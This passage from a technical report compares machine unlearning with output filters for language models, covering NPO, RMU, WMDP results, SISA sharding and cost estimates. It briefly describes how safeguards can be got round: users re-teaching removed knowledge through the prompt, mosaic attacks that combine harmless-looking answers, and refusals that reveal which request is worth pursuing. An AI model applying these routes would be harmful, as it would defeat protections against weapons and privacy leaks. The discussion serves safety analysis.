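It is harder to decide which data to remove when the data are images. CommonCanvas drew something like Mickey Mouse without training on unlicensed copyrighted images of him. Bogen and colleagues treat it as an example of what a model would look like after its developer had successfully deleted all such images and retrained it. Even a complete search for Disney's own pictures would have missed the images that mattered, which were personal photographs from places such as Disney World.

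To prevent this, the developer would have to delete the holiday photographs as well. Similarly, removing Spider-Man could mean deleting pictures of people in Halloween costumes. A model also learns from these pictures what theme parks, crowds and children look like, so deleting them would remove more than the character. The roundtable's second reason for blocking is the effect of such losses on a model's other abilities.

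The choice of boundary also affects what "exact" unlearning means. One developer might delete only the page where the woman's address first appeared, and another might delete every page that mentions her street. Both could retrain from scratch and call the result exact, but the first developer's model would be much more likely to reveal where she lives.

### Knowledge that users bring back

Even if a developer could choose the right boundary and delete everything inside it, a user could still put the missing knowledge into the prompt. Language models can often carry out a task from a description alone, even if their training data contained no examples of it, an ability known as in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on unlearning for this reason.

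They use animals as an example. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer then removes all knowledge of tigers. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it still has the concept of a cat, so a user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the simpler concepts too, which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

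The same could happen with weapons. If a developer deleted every document that used the word "bomb", the model would not know what the word meant. But a user could describe a substance with the right properties, under any name, and the model might work out a recipe from the chemistry it still had. Shumailov and colleagues summarize the effect as

M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and x is a question about the removed subject. With the right explanation in the prompt, the new model answers roughly as the old one did. Better unlearning would not help, because a model that never had the knowledge can learn it from the prompt in the same way.

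This argument relies on illustrations and doesn't measure how often real models can recover removed knowledge. Removal gives little protection if a one-line definition in the prompt is enough to recover it, but more if the prompt must contain most of a weapon recipe, because the model then adds little to what the user already knew. How much the user must supply will differ by subject, and will probably shrink as models get better at reasoning.

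Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument. A stranger who can type the woman's address into a prompt already has it, so the problem hardly arises for her. But Lucy's privacy would still be at risk even if the developer had deleted the sentence about her Saturday plans, because a user who had heard about them elsewhere could type them in, and a model that knew where John lived could supply the city.

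### What a filter has to recognize

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that in-context learning makes content filters necessary even after perfect unlearning. A filter examines one question and one answer, usually a few hundred words, so developers don't need to know whether the model memorized an address, inferred it, read it in the prompt or fetched it from a web page. Similarly, a filter for Mickey Mouse can check the finished picture without anyone knowing which holiday photographs the model learned from.

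An output filter still has to recognize the content, and one that looks for exact matches misses paraphrases, just as an exact search of the training data does. But the developer can add a missed wording to the filter later, whereas a document missed before retraining has already affected the new weights.

Latent information can defeat a filter too. A filter could block the statement that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, but a user could learn in one conversation that she is visiting John that day and in another that John lives in Washington. Shumailov and colleagues mention this kind of approach, known as a mosaic attack, in which a user combines answers that each look harmless. They accept that filtering has limits because the harm in an answer can depend on its context. They add that a refusal can also reveal information. If a model declines to explain one chemical recipe out of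 many, a malicious user learns which one is worth pursuing.

A filter also has to contain some description of what it blocks, as Facebook's tool for intimate images did. If that description were a list of home addresses, anyone who stole it would have the addresses that people most wanted to hide. A classifier that recognizes home addresses in general would not need such a list.

Removal does not entirely avoid this problem. Developers collect new web pages for later models, and some may contain the woman's address again. To exclude it from the next training set, the developer would need to keep her address on a list of information to filter out, even after deleting it from the old data.

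## Effects on the model's other abilities and on legitimate requests

Removing an unwanted subject from a model can damage abilities that users need, so a developer may decide against it even after finding every document about the subject. This was the roundtable's second reason for blocking outputs. Gray and Smith give no measurements of the damage, but other researchers have measured it for the main approximate methods. Filters leave the model's abilities intact but block some legitimate requests.

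### Why changing one subject changes others

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers (the activations), multiplies them by its weights, and passes the result on. Every text goes through the same weights, so changing them for one text can affect all the others.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, use a formula that makes this precise. When a developer trains a layer on one example, the weights change by

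ΔW = −η δ xᵀ

Here η is the step size, and δ records how the error depends on the layer's output. To find out how the same step changes the layer's response to a different text, with activations x′, multiply both sides by x′:

ΔW x′ = −η δ (xᵀx′)

The term in brackets is a single number that measures how much the two texts' activations overlap. If it is zero, the step does not change how the layer processes the second text. The larger it is, the more that processing changes.

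Suppose a layer used only three numbers, for viruses, laboratory methods and cooking. A weapons text might have the activations (3, 2, 0), a vaccine text (3, 1, 0) and a recipe (0, 1, 3). The weapons text's overlap is 13 with itself, 11 with the vaccine text and 2 with the recipe. A step that changes the response to the weapons text would therefore change the response to the vaccine text about 85% as much and to the recipe about 15% as much. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and most don't have such clear meanings.

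Researchers call this overlap entanglement. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites analyses in which harmful and harmless texts from the same field activated largely the same parts of a model. Entanglement could also explain why the roundtable's experts thought unlearning bioweapons might affect essay writing, since texts about bioweapons are also English prose that makes an argument. Retraining from scratch avoids these misdirected steps, but the new model still lacks whatever else it would have learned from the deleted documents.

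### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, minimizes the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the forget set:

L_GA = E_forget[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to text y after prompt x. The usual retain term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, L_retain = −E_retain[log π_θ(y | x)]. Each training step computes both terms on a few examples and adjusts the weights slightly to lower L_GA + λ L_retain.

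L_GA has no lowest value. Cutting the probability of an address from 10% to 1% lowers the logarithm by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.001% to 0.0001%, although the model would by then almost never write the address. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of text that the model has already forgotten, and because of entanglement, every update changes other things in the model too.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can also train a comparison model that has never seen the forgotten ones. With gradient ascent alone, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and its answers became gibberish, a failure the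 paper calls catastrophic collapse. Forgetting, measured by similarity to the comparison model, improved briefly and then got worse, because a model that never learned about an author does not answer in gibberish.

The retain term helps, but the two terms can pull the same weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe a remedy that scales the two gradients to equal length before combining them:

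g = g_retain / ‖g_retain‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖

A step against g makes the model better at the retain set and worse at the forget set, and neither gradient can outweigh the other. The retain set still protects only what it contains or resembles. Developers can also stop training before the model collapses, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

### Negative preference optimization

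Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), removes the incentive to keep pushing. They adapted it from a technique that trains models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and uses no preferred ones. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · E_forget[log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)]

where π_ref is the probability under the original model and β controls how soon the loss levels off. Unlike L_GA, this loss can't fall below zero. With β set to 1, it starts at about 1.39 for each example. Once the model's probability for the text has dropped to a hundredth of the original, the loss is about 0.02, so reducing the probability further gains almost nothing.

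The same thing happens to the size of the training steps. The NPO gradient for each example equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

w = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

This weight is 1 at the start. When the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the weight is about 0.02 if β is 1, but still 0.77 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that when a simple classifier is trained with gradient ascent, its weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. With NPO, the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the weights drift more slowly but do not stop.

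Of the methods tested for making a 7-billion-weight model forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain term matched the comparison model closely enough to pass the statistical test while largely preserving general performance. With a heavier retain term, it passed even when the model had to forget 90% of the authors. TOFU is probably a mild test of entanglement, though, because the model learned about the authors in brief extra training and little of its other knowledge depended on them.

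A model trained with NPO to forget an author still answers questions about that author fluently, but gets the facts wrong. A model that had never heard of the author would do roughly the same, so this counts as success under the formal definition of unlearning. But if a developer used NPO on the woman's address, the model might send strangers to someone else's house. Training a model to reply "I don't know" avoids invented facts, but models that Zhang and colleagues trained this way also gave that reply to common-sense questions.

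### RMU and the questions about weapons

A third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations and ignores the probabilities of words. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove knowledge about weapons. It has four steps:

1. The developer picks a random direction u, a list of numbers with total length 1, and keeps it fixed.
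2. A program runs forget text through the model, reads the activations M_θ(x) at one chosen layer, and measures their distance from c·u, where c sets the length of the target.
3. The program runs retain text through both the modified model and the original, and measures how far the two sets of activations differ.
4. It adjusts the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, and repeats.

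In symbols, with M₀ for the original model:

L_forget = E_forget‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = E_retain‖M_θ(x) − M₀(x)‖²

L = L_forget + α L_retain

After training, text about anthrax should produce activations that the later layers can't use, while retain text should produce nearly the same activations as before. In one model, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200, so that training heavily penalized even small changes on retain text. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that RMU pushes every token of the forget text to the same point, and proposes removing only the information that helps predict the next token. RMU may therefore destroy more than it needs to. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression, because it redirects the activations and may leave the knowledge in the weights. But it still changes the weights and, like any approximate method, can damage other abilities.

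To test RMU, Li and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 of them. They cover knowledge that leads up to a weapon or is closely related to it, because publishing questions about the weapons themselves would have helped attackers. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

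For the forget set, the team used the biology papers behind the questions and passages about hacking from GitHub. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. The team then measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives Li and colleagues' scores before and after RMU, in percent:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
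| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The models lost most of what they knew about the dangerous questions but only one or two points on general knowledge tests. Older methods did much worse. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score by only 4.2 points, yet cut its MMLU score to 44.7% and its conversation test score from 7.33 to 1.00. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* repeated the RMU experiment on Zephyr in 2025 and found a similarly small loss on MMLU, from 58.5% to 56.9%.

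The average score doesn't reflect how much the models lost in neighbouring subjects. After RMU, Zephyr and Yi did no better than guessing on virology, which made them useless to a student of the subject, although Li and colleagues describe the knowledge tested there as introductory. If all 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr's loss of 26.5 points in virology would lower its overall score by less than half a point, so a developer who looked only at that score would hardly notice the loss.

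Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computing to use as a retain set, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia text. They thought that retain text too similar to the forget text would reteach the model the removed knowledge. They also left chemistry out of the unlearning because they weren't sure the safety benefit would be worth the loss of ability.

In a separate experiment, the team removed ordinary school and university subjects from Zephyr. Removing international and professional law lowered the score on those subjects from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score by only 4.4 points, and removing physics lowered the mathematics score by 5.4 points. Scores fell most in the neighbouring subject that had the most in common with the removed one, as the overlap formula would predict.

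A developer might accept a model that knows less virology if it is also less useful for making weapons. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original. A virology student without approval would still have only the public version.

### Many requests, one after another

A developer could remove weapons knowledge once, before release, but privacy requests keep arriving, and the damage from each can add up. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi et al., 2025) calls this cascading degradation. Earlier requests also weaken the model's memory of texts that people will later ask to remove, so training at full strength on those texts removes more than intended. The paper compared requests carried out in sequence with the same requests carried out separately,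 at about the same amount of forgetting. Performance fell more when the requests were carried out in sequence, and the gap widened with each request.

*Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) traces part of the loss of ability to channels inside the model that go dormant as removal requests accumulate, some of which the model also needs for other tasks. Its proposed method tests the model after each request and, if the loss exceeds a set tolerance, restores the model as it was before that request. This protects other users, but the information that the request was meant to remove would still be in the model.

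*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest such test, with 300 successive requests, whereas earlier studies had usually stopped before ten. (This is not the Xu who led the work on Infini-gram mini.) The scores below, in percent, are for general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) after the last request. The reference is a model that was not trained on the forgotten texts.

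| Method | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, maths | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 66.0 | 58.8 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

Part of the damage comes from words that the requests share. Two hundred requests about home addresses might all contain "lives at", and each would lower the probability of that phrase further, until the model could hardly use it. FIT, the team's own method, therefore skips passages that repeat an earlier request unless they contain something new, such as a different name. It also trains more gently on texts that the model depends on heavily, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for each request. When FIT did not choose between gentler and harsher training, Llama's mathematics score ended at 14.1%.

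FIT preserved general knowledge impressively well, but the 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost more than ten points in mathematics. Xu and colleagues also measured how closely each model matched the reference on texts it was supposed to keep. Llama scored only 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, even though its MMLU score was less than half a point below the reference. The texts were short and artificial, and the "harmful" ones were items such as rumours, so the experiment doesn't show whether FIT could remove weapons knowledge with equally small side effects.

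Other methods protect the model's abilities but make it forget less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a test with four successive requests to forget news articles. A model trained with a simplified version of NPO lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Adding a term that separates the text to forget from the text to keep inside the model reduced that figure to 3.0%. But the model with the added term also forgot less with each request, and after four requests the two methods had similar overall scores.

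Belieni and colleagues take a more direct approach based on the overlap between texts. Their method stores the main directions that earlier forget texts used in each layer, and removes those directions from every later update:

G̃ = G(I − P)

G is the planned update, P picks out its part along the stored directions, and I leaves a vector unchanged. If the stored directions fully cover an old text, the new update has no effect on it, so later requests can't undo or deepen the forgetting. The team reports that this preserved more of the model's general performance on TOFU and another test without weakening forgetting. In practice, the method stores only an approximation and gives no guarantee for paraphrases of a forgotten text.

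Each request also leaves fewer directions for later ones. In a hypothetical layer with 4,096 inputs, if each request took up 16 new directions, 256 requests would use all 4,096. Even the 300 requests in Xu and colleagues' test are few for a widely used product, though a chatbot developer might receive far fewer than Google does for its search results.

The damage has shrunk since 2024 by the usual measures. Some methods can now handle hundreds of small removal requests with little loss of general knowledge, whereas gradient ascent destroys a model after far fewer. The evidence is weaker for subjects close to the removed one, where RMU did the most harm and the newer tests of successive requests provide little evidence. It is also unclear how well the results apply to larger models. Yi-34B lost more general knowledge and more knowledge of virology than the much smaller Zephyr, and Xu and colleagues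 tested no model with more than 14 billion weights. The models behind commercial chatbots are probably much larger than any of these.

### Legitimate requests that a filter blocks

A filter leaves the model's knowledge of virology intact, but it may stop a student from getting to it. Two of Anthropic's figures help to estimate how often this happens. Its two-stage classifier flagged 0.05% of queries in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 trial, and Claude Fable 5 passed a question to an older model in less than 5% of sessions. Both figures include questions that the filter was right to flag, so they are upper limits on how often it flagged questions wrongly, not false positive rates.

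Even a low rate can affect many people when harmful requests are rare. Take a hypothetical chatbot that receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- harmful requests blocked: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- harmful requests missed: 50
- legitimate requests blocked: 0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000

This filter blocks about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. If it flagged 0.05% of all requests, as Anthropic's classifier did in the trial, it would block at most 50,000 legitimate ones.

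A filter for biological weapons might often block questions about viruses by mistake, but it would rarely block requests for recipes. If one million of the 100 million requests were about biology and all the errors occurred among them, the filter would wrongly block one in ten biology requests. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a serious problem in one subject, just as the MMLU average hid the loss of virology.

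### Finding and correcting the damage

The filter records each block, so the developer can investigate its errors. Experts could read a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,950 blocked requests and estimate how many were legitimate and which subjects they concerned. The developer could then change the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the others. The filter would miss another 50 harmful requests but let through about 90,000 more legitimate ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what people could do with the answers to those 50 requests, but the developer can estimate both effects and reverse the decision the next day.

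A log of blocked requests doesn't include the harmful requests the filter missed. To find those, the developer has to review a sample of the traffic that got through or hire people to attack the system.

Unlearning produces no comparable record. The developer can test the model before and after unlearning and compare the scores, which is how Li and colleagues found the loss in virology. But this detects losses only in the subjects tested, and a model has far more uses than any test covers.

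Correcting the damage is also slower. Unlearning methods have settings, such as λ and α, that balance forgetting against retention, but changing one means training the model again and repeating the tests. A bad setting may not show up until the model has handled several unlearning requests. In the chain of news articles, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* also tested the added term at a lower strength. After two requests, the model scored 0.415 for retained knowledge, about the same as the 0.405 it scored at full strength. After the third, it scored 0.103, compared with 0.441 at full strength.

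## What retraining, unlearning and filtering cost

Cost was the third reason for blocking outputs given at the July 2025 roundtable, but Gray and Smith included no prices in their summary. Retraining a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while one run of approximate unlearning on a small model may cost about a dollar in computing. A filter adds to the cost of every answer, so its total cost depends on how many people use the model.

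### Retraining the whole model

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch AI thinks the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and it multiplied those hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the chips' loss of value and the price of electricity, gave the same total. Both estimates depend on the number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

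Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for estimating the price of a run from the amount of computation:

cost = C / (F × u × 3600) × p

C is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, F is a chip's peak number of operations per second, u is the fraction of that peak it reaches in practice, and p is the price of a chip-hour. The estimate uses 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for F, with assumed ranges of 0.15 to 0.35 for u during most of the training and $1.50 to $3.00 for p. A hypothetical run of 10²⁶ operations, with u at 0.25 and p at $2, would need about 112 million chip-hours and cost $225 million. With u at 0.15, it would cost about $375 million.

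Retraining is still much cheaper than developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research that a developer would not have to repeat. Retraining would also take less staff time. Epoch AI earlier attributed 29–49% of development costs to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6% to energy.

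In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and calculated that it would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*. The most expensive run by then had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, but still hundreds of millions of dollars.

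Retraining also takes months. Training Grok 4 took as many chip-hours as 100,000 H100s provide in about 100 days. According to Epoch AI, the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. It expects that developers planning runs longer than nine months would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Developers have a similar reason not to retrain an old model to remove an address, because they could use those months of computing to train a better model.

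Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI model disgorgement* that a retrained model can behave quite differently from the original. Even with the same data, small changes to the training process can alter a model enough to disrupt the products that other companies have built on it. Those companies would have to test their products again after every retraining. If a developer could retrain a model like Grok 4 every week, it would spend over $25 billion a year.

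### Retraining only the affected part

SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, reduces the amount of retraining by dividing the data in advance. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe how it works:

1. The developer splits the training data at random into S shards and puts each document in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. It feeds in the shard's data in slices and saves the model's weights before adding each new slice.
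3. To answer a question, the system runs every model and combines their answers, by a majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
4. To remove a document, the developer finds the model whose shard contains it, returns to the weights it saved before that slice, and retrains from there without the document.

With 20 shards, removing one document means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. Dividing each shard into slices reduces that retraining by up to a third on average, because the developer can keep the training done before the document appeared. With 50 slices per shard, one removal takes on average about 3.4% of the computation needed for a full retraining.

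The saving shrinks when the developer has to remove several documents, because they are likely to be in different shards. Any given shard escapes K random removals with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards and 50 documents, the expected number of affected shards is 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18.5. The table shows how quickly this number rises, ignoring slicing.

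| Documents removed together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many removals as shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous requests across several shards among SISA's limitations. Handling the 50 removals one at a time would be worse, since each would require retraining a whole shard. In total, that would take as much computation as two and a half full retrainings.

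K counts documents, and one person's request may involve many of them. If the woman's address appears on 50 pages scattered at random through the data, her request alone would affect about 18.5 of the 20 shards on average. Based on a study of requests to Google, Bourtoule and colleagues expected removals of around one item per million. At that rate, 3,200 of OLMo's 3.2 billion training documents would have to be removed, and SISA would need more than 1,000 shards to save time on a batch of that size.

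More shards make each model weaker because it learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices. On shopping records, it carried out eight removals 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers it carried out 18 removals 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, 39 removals were only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. (The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses.)

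They reduced this loss by starting every model from one already trained on ImageNet, then using SISA only for a second, smaller set of images. With ten shards, accuracy by the same measure fell by less than one point. However, only images in the second set become cheaper to remove. To remove a photograph from the first set, the developer would have to retrain the starting model and then everything built on it. A chatbot's developer would face the same problem if the woman's address was in the web pages used for the first and most expensive stage of training.

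SISA can also increase the computation needed for each answer. If a chatbot consisted of 20 models, each as large as the original, every answer would take about 20 times as much. Smaller models would need less computation but would probably give worse answers. Achille and colleagues mention slower responses, extra storage and lower accuracy as drawbacks of dividing the data more finely. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the developer must store about 1,000 sets of weights. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still tests its variants of SISA on image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large chatbot.

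A developer can't apply SISA to a model already trained in the usual way. Training on every document adjusted the same weights, so no separate part of the model corresponds to one shard of the data. The developer would have to divide the data into shards and pay for at least one full retraining before SISA saved anything.

Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training, can help a little. Gray and Smith suggest restarting from the last checkpoint before the model saw the unwanted data, as do Achille and colleagues. If that data is one page at a random point in a single pass through the training set, the developer avoids repeating half the run on average. If it is 50 scattered pages, the first is likely to appear about 2% of the way through, so the developer has to repeat almost everything. Achille and colleagues recommend leaving data that people are likely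 to want removed until the end of training, but admit that developers often can't predict which data that will be.

### The work around an approximate unlearning run

Approximate unlearning avoids most of this computation. According to IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, Nathalie Baracaldo's team reduced the toxicity of a Llama model's output from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds, without making the model less accurate on other tasks. On eight H100s rented at $2 an hour each, a run of that length would cost about a dollar. A much larger model would need more chips and time, but even a run a thousand times as expensive would cost only about $1,000.

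Before the training run, the developer has to find the data for the forget set. Based on Xu and colleagues' figures, indexing all of Common Crawl would take 28,500 machine-hours, but the developer could reuse the index for later requests.

After an unlearning run, the developer has to check that the model no longer reveals the information and that its other abilities are intact. A few hours of questions might be enough to check for an address. Weapons knowledge needs much more testing, because determined people will try to recover it. People spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's newer filter, which gives some idea of the effort, although a filter is a different kind of safeguard. A later unlearning run changes the weights again, so the developer can't rely on the old results alone.

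Changing one model does not change others the developer has already built from it. IBM points out that flaws in a published base model carry over to many other models and applications. A developer with a chat model, a smaller version of it and ten versions customized for business customers would have to update and test all twelve. Any filter that uses a linear probe may also need retraining, because unlearning changes the activations the probe reads.

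If each of the twelve models needed a $1,000 run and 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, one round of unlearning would cost $60,000, and monthly rounds would cost $720,000 a year. These figures are invented, and a developer with strict safety tests could spend many times more. Even at 100 times these figures, monthly rounds would cost $72 million a year, far less than retraining a model like Grok 4 once.

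The price of computing therefore does little to explain why developers avoid approximate unlearning. Baracaldo gave a different explanation: "Methods to unlearn are still in their infancy and they don't yet scale well". The IBM article also mentions models that forget too much. Achille and colleagues describe methods that estimate how a document affected the weights, subtract that effect, and add random noise to hide whatever the estimate missed. A quicker estimate saves computation but misses more, so it needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

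### Waiting for the next retraining

Saving up requests for a scheduled retraining, as Liu suggested, would spread the cost of exact unlearning. If a $490 million run covered 10,000 requests, each would cost $49,000. If the developer was already planning to train a new model from scratch, the requests would add only the cost of finding and deleting the data.

The roundtable's experts doubted that developers would make the queued deletions when training a new model, because the deletions might weaken it and because a new release may be only an update of an old model. An updated model has still learned from the woman's address, so her request would remain in the queue.

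Even with regular retraining, people would have to wait for their information to be removed. Suppose a developer finalizes its training data once a year and then trains for three months. Someone who asks for her address to be removed just after the data are finalized would wait 15 months for a model without it. The average wait would be nine months, plus any time for safety testing before release. That may be too slow to satisfy privacy law. The developer would also have to retire the old model, which could inconvenience customers who had built products on it.

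Filters can block information until the next retraining removes it. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) recommends filters for everyday safety and exact unlearning, or unlearning with a formal guarantee, for legally significant requests. Filters keep answers fast, and these forms of unlearning give the company a record it can defend in an audit. The company would have to maintain both, but a list of addresses to block would cost very little to run.

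### What a filter adds to each answer

A filter's inference overhead is the extra computation it uses for each question and answer. This overhead is highest for classifiers that are language models and process the whole conversation.

*Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that Anthropic's first such system added 23.7% to inference costs. The researchers applied estimated prices for input and output tokens to a random sample of Claude.ai queries. They assumed that the classifiers would run efficiently, for example by reusing their work on earlier parts of a conversation. A less efficient setup would cost more. They had already reduced the overhead by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another 2025 post, Anthropic gave a similar figure of about 25% for using Haiku to guard Sonnet, and reported that it might save much of this by reusing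 the main model's computations.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared how much computation later designs used with that of their older design, which had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The table gives each system's computation as a percentage of the older design's, and the number of serious weaknesses that attackers found per 1,000 attempts.

| System | Cost relative to the older design | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
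|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| Linear probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.005 |

Reading the prompt and answer together made the system safer but 50% more expensive. The team then put a smaller classifier in front, so that the larger one read only about 10% of the traffic. It also switched to a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which by itself cut the cost to about a third. The smaller classifier then accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, because it still read all the traffic.

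The final version replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in computation with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-weight model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The 3.5% in the table is a share of the older filter's cost, not of the chatbot's total inference cost. If the older filter added 23.7% to the total, the new one would add about 0.8%. This fits Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports roughly 1% overhead for traffic to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 is expensive to run, and the same filter could add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. All these figures come from Anthropic and concern filters for weapons knowledge, so another company's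 overhead could be quite different.

### When a filter is cheaper than retraining

A filter becomes more expensive as people use the model more, whereas the price of a retraining doesn't depend on use. If I is the yearly cost of inference, h the filter's overhead, n the number of retrainings a year and R the price of each, the filter is cheaper when

h × I < n × R

A hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference could meet its removal requests either with two $100 million retrainings, for a total of $200 million, or with a filter. A filter with the 23.7% overhead of 2025 would cost $237 million, slightly more than retraining. With a 1% overhead, it would cost $10 million, a twentieth as much as retraining.

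The number of requests matters because it affects how often the developer has to retrain. If everyone can wait, two retrainings could cover 10,000 requests. If each request needs a quick response, the developer might have to retrain far more often, and even the 2025 filter would soon be cheaper than retraining.

Large developers now spend far more than this on computing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers more than inference, but it suggests a developer could plausibly spend $20 billion a year on inference. The table shows what the two filters would cost at different levels of use.

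| Yearly inference cost | Filter at 23.7% | Filter at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $23.7 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $237 million | $10 million |
| $20 billion | $4.74 billion | $200 million |

At $20 billion, even the 1% filter would cost as much as two $100 million retrainings. A developer of that size would probably have more expensive models, though. Two retrainings at the price Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would cost $980 million, much more than the filter. Whether a filter is cheaper therefore depends on how much traffic the model gets, how much overhead the filter adds, and how many retrainings the requests would require.

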